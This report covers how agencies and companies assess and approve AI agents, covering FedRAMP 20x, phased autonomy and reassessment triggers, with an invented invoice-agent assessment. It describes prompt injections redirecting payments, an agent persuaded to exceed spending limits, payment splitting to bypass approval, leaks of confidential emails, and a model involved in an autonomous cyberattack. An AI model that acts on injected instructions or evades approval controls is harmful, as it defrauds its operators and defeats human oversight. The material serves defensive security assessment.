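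Under Rev5, a provider might write a paragraph explaining that engineers review every change before release. It could instead, under 20x, run a nightly program that compares the running system with the approved copy and reports any difference. An agency would then learn of an unapproved change within a day, whereas a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a period that has already ended.

Agencies can use such evidence only if their software can read it. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires providers to publish current information about their service in both ordinary language and JSON, a format that programs can process. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a May preview of the rules for agencies, required agencies' compliance tools to read and produce such files. In the same round of changes, FedRAMP moved persistent validation and notices of significant changes out of the indicators and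 into its certification rules.

Frequently collected evidence can still be wrong if the program collecting it checks the wrong thing. In late January 2026, a nightly program that read Microsoft 365 Copilot's data-loss setting would have reported that the rule was on, even though Copilot was summarizing confidential email. To detect the failure, the program would have needed to send an email labeled confidential and ask Copilot about it. An agency that receives machine-generated evidence should therefore find out whether each result comes from reading a setting or from testing the control.

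Like other vendor evidence, 20x evidence also can't show whether an agency gave its agent the right permissions.

### Authorizations of agentic products

Some products with AI agents have passed through this system. *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (Edwards, 2026) reports on one that Vanta sells as an "agentic trust platform" for compliance work. Class C roughly corresponds to the old moderate level. Vanta received its certification in July, presumably through the pilot program, because the first company to earn Class C under the full 2026 rules was Perplexity, in the autumn.

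By November 3, according to Will, OpenAI's ChatGPT also had a pilot Class C certification, and nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had started the process. The General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture can now use Perplexity's Enterprise and API platform, which provides web search and answers with sources. An agency that wanted to use Perplexity's Comet browser agent would have to check whether the certification covers it.

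These certifications apply to cloud services. Each agency decides separately whether to let a particular agent act with particular permissions inside the agency, and FedRAMP's preview rules required agencies to send FedRAMP a copy of the authorization letter. No agency appears to have published such a decision for an AI agent along with the assessor's findings and the risks the official accepted.

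Agencies have good reason to keep unrepaired weaknesses secret, but they could still publish the agent's permitted tasks, the conditions of its authorization and the events that would make officials reconsider it. This information wouldn't help an attacker much. Other organizations could use it to see what a federal official considers acceptable, which they can't learn from a list of certified products.

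### Low-risk tasks and phased access

The May 2026 guidance from the five countries' cybersecurity agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is the closest thing to an official position on which agents an approver should allow. The agencies write that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering alternatives for repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value.

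Under this advice, the records agent might not qualify, because the requests contain home addresses. The agency could remove the addresses before the agent reads the text, or have people continue to sort the requests. The guidance is a recommendation, so an authorizing official could also approve the agent as it is, but would have to justify going against the advice of the government's security agencies.

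For tasks that do qualify, the agencies recommend starting with limited access and autonomy and increasing both in phases. Tuan and Sanyal define four levels of autonomy, which could serve as the phases for the records agent:

| Level | What the agent would do |
|---|---|
| Suggest | Propose an office for each request, which a clerk accepts or changes |
| Plan | Propose how to sort a batch, which a clerk approves before the agent starts |
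| Execute | Assign clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a clerk |
| Delegate | Assign every request and report afterwards |

At the lowest level, the agency can compare the agent's proposals with the clerks' decisions at little risk. If they rarely differ, the official can allow the next level, and if errors increase, the official can return the agent to a lower one. Anthropic also released Claude for Chrome in phases, but mainly by admitting more users, whereas the agencies want organizations to increase what the agent can do.

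High-impact actions should wait for a person's approval at every level. The agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. A clerk can easily correct a wrong assignment, but a deleted request may be unrecoverable, so the agent could eventually make assignments alone and still have no permission to delete requests.

The agencies would use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's access or roll it back. However, they don't say what result would justify expansion, and they write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible". An official who follows the guidance would therefore be relying on evidence that the agencies themselves consider weak, which is a reason to make each expansion small and easy to reverse. The weak evidence may also explain why the agencies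 limit agents to low-risk tasks, where wrongly expanding access does less harm.

### Changes that reopen an approval

An authorization decision can list events after which the official must review it. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an organization connects an outside scheduling tool to an agent that handles customer support tickets, without properly reviewing the tool's privileges. The agent checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker who compromises the tool can then use the agent's stored permissions to manage customers' accounts, and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. If adding a tool had triggered a reassessment, someone would have examined the tool's access before connecting it.

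Vendors can also change an approved product. In August 2026, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 models to government users through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorization. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reports that the release came weeks after one of the models was involved in an autonomous cyberattack. The product kept its authorization, but an agency's earlier tests of how an agent behaved in it would have covered an older model.

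The agency doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment after every change. The assessor can work out which results the change affects:

| Trigger | Results that may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How often the agent follows injections or uses stray credentials | Behavior tests on the agent's real tasks |
| New tool or credential | What the agent can reach | Forbidden requests sent with each credential |
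| New source of text, such as attachments | Which outsiders can influence the agent | Injection tests through that source |
| Higher level of autonomy | Which errors a person would catch | Tests of every action that no longer needs approval |
| Failed control or security incident | Every conclusion that relied on the control | The failed test, then tests of the controls behind it |

The UK AI Security Institute's experience suggests that a large increase in what models can do is another trigger, even if the organization's own settings stay the same.

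Triggers work only if someone notices the change. Under control CM-4 in SP 800-53, an organization analyzes the security effects of a change before making it. This works for changes the agency makes itself, but a vendor may replace a model without asking. The agency can require advance notice in the contract, or choose a product that lets it keep a fixed model version until it has tested the next one.

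Tuan and Sanyal propose to enforce reassessment automatically. Their "trust certificate" would record what the agent may do, the test scenarios, the results, the verdict and the date. A digital signature would tie the certificate to one combination of program code, model version and version of the ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules from which their system generates tests. If the code, model or ontology changed, the certificate would become invalid, and the software that runs the agents would not deploy the agent.

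This would prevent a vendor from quietly using an old approval for a new model, provided the vendor reports the version accurately. It would miss some other changes, such as an administrator giving the records agent's account access to another mailbox, because the code, model and ontology would stay the same. A stronger certificate would also cover a dated list of the agent's credentials and what each one allows. Naming a single model may not be enough either, because Anthropic's filters can pass some requests to an older model that is easier to hijack.

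The certificate is still a design. Its signature can prove which version someone tested, but not whether the tests were good. Tuan and Sanyal would require the test scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations. In their pilot, the ontology-based scenarios covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements on average, compared with 33.1% for a common method based on invented user types. When they ran the scenarios against agents with planted faults, the ontology-based ones caught 40%, the lowest share of the four methods. With only 25 faults, the ranking could be due to chance, but a certificate based on these scenarios would have left many problems undetected.

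### Whether agents change too fast to approve

Critics of point-in-time approval can cite much of this evidence. Datadog Security Labs found two events missing from Copilot Studio's log less than a month after a successful retest. Federal authorizations have traditionally lasted up to three years, longer than many models stay in service. Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust* reports that FedRAMP's director and chief of staff want to move the government from point-in-time assessments to persistent assurance.

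An agent can change even when nobody updates it. In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) point out that agents keep information between sessions and take in new material as they work, so an agent may stop behaving as it did when someone approved it. They conclude that organizations can't treat validation as a one-time decision. They recommend saving copies of an agent's memory, so that operators can restore an earlier state, and monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports.

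This is a strong argument against approving an agent once and never checking it again, but approval is still necessary. To detect drift, a monitoring team has to know what the agent was like before. Bengio and colleagues want operators to be able to tell an agent that is still in its validated state from one that has drifted, and the cybersecurity agencies recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline. If the records agent opens a personnel file, the log shows that it did, but whether this was a violation depends on what the official had allowed.

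Under NIST's framework, an official can replace a fixed expiry date with ongoing authorization, which means regularly using new monitoring results to review the decision to let the system operate. A system qualifies only after an official has granted an initial authorization and the agency has a continuous monitoring program.

Monitoring also detects some changes much faster than others. A program can compare the agent's permissions with the approved list every hour and report any difference immediately. Changes in the agent's behavior take longer to detect. Suppose the records agent assigned 1% of requests wrongly when the official approved it, and the true rate then doubles to 2%. If the agency accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would have to check about 900 assignments for a roughly 80% chance of detecting the increase. At 45 requests a day, that would take 20 working days. Waiting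 to collect enough data would be too slow for rare but serious errors.

An official can approve limits on an agent instead of trying to approve everything it might do. The decision can fix the agent's tools, credentials and data, and let the vendor update the model as long as it still passes a set of tests. The official then has to make a new decision when the agent needs a new credential, but not for each model update. This works only if the agency could tolerate the worst the model could do within those limits.

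### What allows an approver to refuse

Officials who have the power to deny authorization may find it hard to use. In *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, Dudley and Burke (2026) investigated FedRAMP's approval of one of Microsoft's biggest cloud products. In 2024, federal reviewers criticized the "lack of proper detailed security documentation". For years, Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected sensitive information as it moved between servers, and the reviewers couldn't vouch for the product's security. FedRAMP approved the product anyway. Tony Sager, a computer scientist and National Security Agency veteran, called the result "security theater".

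In this case the procedure worked up to the decision. Experts examined the documents and reported in writing that important information was missing, but the gaps did not lead to a refusal. To prevent this, an organization can decide before the assessment which evidence it requires, and treat anything still missing on the decision date as a failed test. Otherwise, a vendor that provides no evidence may do better than one that provides evidence of a flaw.

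The approver also needs criteria written down before the results are known. Tuan and Sanyal's system uses pass rates. It approves an agent that passes at least 95% of the test scenarios, sends one that passes 80% to 95% to a person for review, and blocks the rest. A fixed threshold makes it harder to argue afterwards that a disappointing score is good enough. But an overall pass rate can hide the most serious failures. If five of 100 scenarios tested for data leaks, an agent could leak data in all five and still be approved. Serious failures need their own criteria, such as refusing any agent whose credentials let it delete records.

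Finally, the approver needs enough authority to withstand pressure from the people who want the agent. A security manager who reports to the head of the project can write a critical memo but probably can't stop the launch. The federal framework gives the decision to a senior official responsible for both the agency's operations and the risk, who can therefore weigh a delay against a possible breach. The decision should also come before any trial grows, because refusing an agent that hundreds of employees already use means taking away a tool they depend on.

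Approving an agent with conditions is often a sensible compromise, but it can also be a way to avoid refusing. An unrepaired finding may stay in the plan of action long after its deadline if missing the deadline has no consequences. The official can write the consequence into the authorization. For example, the official could require the administrator to disable the records agent's account on March 1 if it can still change legal deadlines that day, and have the clerks sort the requests until the repair passes its test.

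## A worked assessment of an invoice agent, from control list to approval

The company, vendor, agent and test results in this example are invented. A wholesaler wants an AI agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads suppliers' emails, matches each invoice to a purchase order and submits the payment. A manager has to approve any payment of $10,000 or more. The finance director is the approver for the deployment, and the assessor is a security engineer from another department.

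OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) describes a simulated vendor-management system where people can practice attacking agents that process invoices. In *Agentic Threats*, Howe (2025) attacked a similar agent. It correctly refused an invoice $1,000 over its limit but approved one after Howe appealed to its goal of working quickly. It then refused an invoice $1,500 over the limit until Howe reminded it of the earlier approval. Howe recommends fixed checks in program code where possible. The wholesaler's $10,000 limit is such a check because the payment system applies it whatever the agent decides.

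### Evidence for the ten controls

The vendor lists ten controls and truthfully states that all are available. The assessor tests them in a copy of the company's systems that has the same settings but invented suppliers and no connection to a bank. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends running complete tasks in such a copy and checking what the agent changed as well as its final answer, so the assessor reads the payment records after each test.

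| Control | What happened in the test copy | State |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | All 40 test payments appeared under the agent's own account | Operating |
| Narrow permissions | The systems refused four forbidden requests sent with the agent's credential and accepted two permitted ones | Operating |
| Tool allow-list | Calls to three unlisted tools failed, and calls to listed tools worked | Operating |
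| Injection filter | The filter removed 50 known injections and let 50 ordinary invoices through | Operating |
| Emergency stop | Payments ceased within 20 seconds, including those already in the queue | Operating |
| Payment approval | The system held an $18,000 payment but accepted two of $9,000 for the same invoice | Enabled but failing |
| Data-loss rule | The agent ignored confidential emails in the inbox but used one from the Disputes folder | Enabled but failing |
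| Audit log | All 40 tool calls appeared, without amounts or account numbers | Enabled but failing |
| Outbound network limits | The setting was off, and the agent's machine reached an outside server | Not enabled |
| Spending cap | The setting was blank, and the system accepted $240,000 of payments in an hour | Not enabled |

The approval records show a manager's name beside every payment of $10,000 or more, as required, so an assessor could easily have passed the payment approval control. Sage Intacct's *Procure to Pay workflow controls*, a guide for users of its accounting software, gives the reason for each control, the evidence for it and how to test it. For purchase orders, it suggests checking whether there is a threshold below which no approval is needed. The wholesaler has such a threshold for payments, so the assessor tried to split a large payment into smaller ones.

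The emergency stop passes, but the 20 seconds begin only when someone presses the button. Staff could take days to notice an attack, because the log doesn't show where the agent sent money.

### The 300 injection attempts

The assessor next leaves the filter on and emails the agent 300 invoices containing instructions to pay a different bank account. In six cases (2%), the agent submits a payment with the attacker's account number instead of the supplier's. The agent has no permission to edit supplier records, but the payment system lets anyone submitting a payment enter a different account number. The narrow permissions therefore operate as designed but still allow the most damaging action.

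The assessor counts a case as soon as the agent tries to change the bank details. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (*GreyZone*, 2026) used a stricter definition in a similar test. In one run, their banking agent chose the attacker as payee and then asked the user to confirm. They recorded the attack as unsuccessful because no money moved. An approver needs both counts because the confirmation request may have been all that prevented a loss. At the wholesaler, all six payments were under $10,000, and the test system accepted them without asking anyone.

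One attack tool can miss weaknesses that another finds. Zhou and colleagues ran four automated attack tools against 46 scenarios, using agents with older models. The best tools succeeded in 15 scenarios, and all four together in 18. None completed an attack in either banking scenario, but Zhou and colleagues warn that such a result doesn't show an agent is secure. The wholesaler's assessor uses two tools and writes some attacks by hand. A large test is affordable. One tool in the study used between half a cent and two cents' worth of AI processing per run, so 300 runs would cost less than $6, not counting the agent's own processing or the assessor's time.

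The wholesaler's filter had removed all 50 known injections, and the six injections that succeeded were newly written. In a bill-payment test in *AutoDojo* (2026), one filter likewise stopped every fixed injection, and the researchers also tried injections with different wording.

Suppose attackers send the company 200 such invoices in a year. If each has a 2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is about 98%. Even if none of the 300 test attempts had succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 1%, so the probability of at least one success in a year could still be as high as about 87%. To show that this probability was below 5%, the assessor would need about 11,700 test attempts without a success.

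Real attempts aren't independent. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, tested a payment agent by replaying attacks that people had written for a contest, and two of the 790 contest sessions accounted for half of the forbidden transfers. Four of the six successful attacks on the wholesaler's agent likewise share one wording, so an attacker might succeed on the first try with that wording or fail 200 times without it. The 98% is therefore only a rough guide, but the company clearly can't rely on the model and the filter to protect its money.

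Two hundred attempts a year is an assumption, though criminals already send fraudulent invoices to human staff. Business email compromise, a type of fraud that often involves redirected payments, caused $3 billion in losses in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's internet crime center.

### Why the decision turns on the payment controls

Once an injection gets past the filter and the model, only the payment controls can stop the money from leaving. A $9,000 payment needs no approval, and with no spending cap, an attacker can get $90,000 by having the agent submit ten of them. Working payment controls might prevent the loss or limit it. Lowering the 2% would make losses less frequent but would not limit their size.

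Splitting a payment is an old way around approval limits. An article from the accountants' institute ICAEW, *Embedding the science of behaviour to improve controls* (2026), describes it as so common that even risk and audit leaders do it. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) explain why a better check on each payment doesn't help. In their example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each one passes, but the $270 total breaks the daily limit, which can't be detected by looking at any single purchase.

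The payment system therefore has to add up the payments to each supplier. SAP, which makes business software, documents a fraud-detection rule with one threshold for a single invoice and another for the sum of a supplier's invoices. The wholesaler needs a similar rule that holds payments before they go out, because an alert afterwards may come too late to recover the money.

A spending cap can fail when two payments arrive at the same moment, because the system may compare each with the same remaining budget and accept both. The payment design in *AESP* (2026) prevents this by checking the budget and reserving the money in one step. But it approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies allows it, so a generous emergency policy could override a strict daily one. An assessor has to test for both problems.

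The vendor's list has no control over who receives the money. Uchibeke's study suggests that such a control could be very effective. With the models alone, 140 of 76,842 attacks led to a transfer to a forbidden recipient. When a fixed check compared each transfer with the payment rules, including a list of permitted recipients, none of 69,297 attacks did. The check still let 25,370 payments through. Uchibeke's company sells the check, and the tests used a simulated bank with correctly configured rules, so the wholesaler would have to test its own version. A recipient check also wouldn't stop an approved supplier from overcharging, which is another reason to have a spending cap.

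Suppliers sometimes change banks, so someone must be able to update the list. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* recommends confirming every new payee and change of bank details through a separate channel, even when the request comes from a colleague. Eftsure sells payment security, but its advice costs little to follow. A clerk can phone the supplier on the number already on file, never on one printed in the invoice.

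### The findings as the approver receives them

"Payment approval: partially effective" would tell the finance director almost nothing. A useful finding begins with what could happen to the company. It then gives the evidence in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, names who should make the repair, and states which result will close the finding. The assessor's report puts the largest possible losses first:

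1. **A split invoice avoids approval.** The agent can pay out $10,000 or more without a manager seeing it. On November 12, it received an $18,000 invoice that asked for two installments, and the payment system accepted both. The same requests also worked when the assessor sent them directly with the agent's credential. The payments administrator should make the system add up all payments for an order and hold any that brings the total to $10,000. To close the finding, the system must hold the second $9,000 payment, including when it arrives a week later, and still accept an ordinary $9,000 invoice.

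2. **The agent has no spending cap.** An attacker could keep taking money until someone noticed. On November 10, the cap was blank, and the test system accepted 30 payments of $8,000 in an hour. The finance team should set a daily cap slightly above last year's busiest day. To close the finding, the system must refuse the first payment over the cap, and accept only one of two simultaneous payments when there is room for one.

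3. **The agent can send data anywhere.** An injection could make it send contracts or bank details to an attacker. On November 10, the assessor reached an outside server from the agent's machine. The IT team should allow connections only to the services the agent needs. To close the finding, the outside server must be unreachable by every route the agent has, while invoice processing still works.

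4. **The agent can use confidential letters about disputes.** It could reveal the company's legal position to a supplier. On November 16, it repeated a planted phrase from a labeled email in the Disputes folder. The vendor has to repair the rule. Until then, the IT team should move the folder to a mailbox that the agent can't open. To close the finding, no planted phrase may appear from any folder, and the agent must still find an unlabeled test email.

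5. **The log doesn't show where money went.** After a wrong payment, staff couldn't tell from the log which account number the agent had entered. On November 17, all 40 test calls lacked amounts and account numbers. The vendor should add them, or the IT team should record them in the payment system. To close the finding, the assessor must be able to find a test payment of $1,234.56 in the log, with its account number.

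The filter does what the vendor says it does, so the report should list the 2% success rate as residual risk, next to the recommendation for a recipient check, and not as a finding against the filter. The fifth finding also affects how the company makes the repair. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise preventing agents from writing to logs, so the company should keep the new records where the agent can't write to them.

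### Refusal, drafts only or full launch

The finance director has three realistic choices:

| Decision | What the agent may do | Main remaining danger | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing | Fraudulent invoices still reach the clerks | Clerks keep doing all the work |
| Drafts only | Prepare payments for a clerk to submit | A clerk submits a bad draft | Clerks check every payment |
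| Full launch | Submit payments itself | Repeated payments just under $10,000 | Little staff time, possibly large losses |

A full launch is hard to defend on this evidence because two of the controls meant to limit losses aren't working. It could become reasonable once both controls pass their retests and the recipient check is in place.

For a drafts-only launch, the company has to remove the agent's permission to submit payments, and the assessor has to confirm that the payment system rejects submissions made with the agent's credential. *Provable Compliance* (2026) describes a design with the same separation, in which the agent can use its ordinary credential to review invoices and propose payments, but the payment service doesn't accept that credential as authority to pay. The design also ties each approval to a digest, a short code calculated from the payment's exact contents. If anyone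 changes the account number after a clerk approves the draft, the code no longer matches. The assessor can test this by approving a draft, editing it and trying to submit it.

The clerks are then the main protection, and they may not look closely. Auth0's *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks* describes an OWASP scenario in which a malicious invoice leads an agent to recommend an urgent payment, which the finance manager approves, trusting the agent's explanation. *A2AS* (2025) suggests having a person confirm bank account numbers, but concedes that employees can't reliably check the details of large volumes of invoices. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) observes that research has focused more on attacks against agents than on people's susceptibility to deception by a compromised agent.

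The company can make the clerks' job easier by showing the account number on file beside the one in the draft. The payment system should supply the number on file, because a hijacked agent could misstate it. The assessor can also plant drafts with altered account numbers and count how many the clerks catch. If they catch all 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%.

Suppose the clerks miss one bad draft in ten. The chance that a single malicious invoice leads to a payment then falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one loss in 200 attempts falls from about 98% to about 33%. A drafts-only launch is much safer than a full one, but a 33% chance of a loss is too high for a permanent arrangement.

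### How two approvers could differ

The payment system's supplier can deliver the recipient check in six weeks. A cautious finance director could refuse to let the agent start before then. The cybersecurity agencies recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and preparing payments to suppliers is arguably neither. Nobody has measured how carefully these clerks check drafts. The company has processed invoices without an agent for years, so waiting another six weeks would take only some staff time. Once the agent is in use, the finance team may also press for it to be allowed to submit payments before the repairs are ready.

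Another finance director could approve a drafts-only launch based on the same report. The same agencies recommend phased deployment, and an agent that only writes drafts can't move money. At 200 malicious invoices a year, about 23 would arrive in six weeks. If the clerks miss one bad draft in ten, the chance of a loss in those six weeks is about 5%. Refusing the agent wouldn't remove the risk of fraud, because the clerks would still receive invoices with false bank details. The drafts would also show how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, which the company needs to know before it lets the agent do more.

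Both directors accept the findings, and neither would approve a full launch. They disagree about whether the clerks will check the drafts and whether six weeks of staff time is worth a risk of about 5%. Results from the planted drafts could settle much of the first disagreement. The second depends on how much the company could afford to lose, which the directors have to decide rather than the assessor.

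### The approval, its expiry date and its triggers

Suppose the finance director approves a drafts-only launch on December 1, 2026. Before the agent starts, the IT team must turn on the outbound network limits and move the Disputes folder, and the payment system must refuse submissions from the agent. The recipient check and the repaired payment approval, spending cap and log must all pass their tests by January 15. If any of them fails, the IT team disables the agent's account that day.

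The approval expires on March 1, 2027. Three months gives the company enough drafts to compare with the clerks' corrections, without letting the November tests get too old. The IT team sets the agent's credentials to expire on the same date, so the agent will stop even if everyone forgets the review.

Some events require a review before March:

- If the vendor changes the model or the filter, the assessor repeats the 300 injection attempts with new wording.
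- If the agent gets another tool, mailbox or permission, the assessor tests what it can now reach.
- If the company raises the approval limit or the spending cap, the assessor repeats the splitting and cap tests.
- If a clerk submits a planted draft with a false account number, the finance director decides whether drafting can continue before the recipient check is ready.
- If money reaches an account that isn't on file, staff press the emergency stop and the approval lapses.

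In March, the finance director could let the agent submit payments of up to $500 each to accounts on file, with a total cap of $5,000 a day. If the recipient check and the cap both work, an attacker with full control of the agent can make the company pay its suppliers too much or too early, up to $5,000 a day. The company could probably recover most of that money by calling the suppliers.
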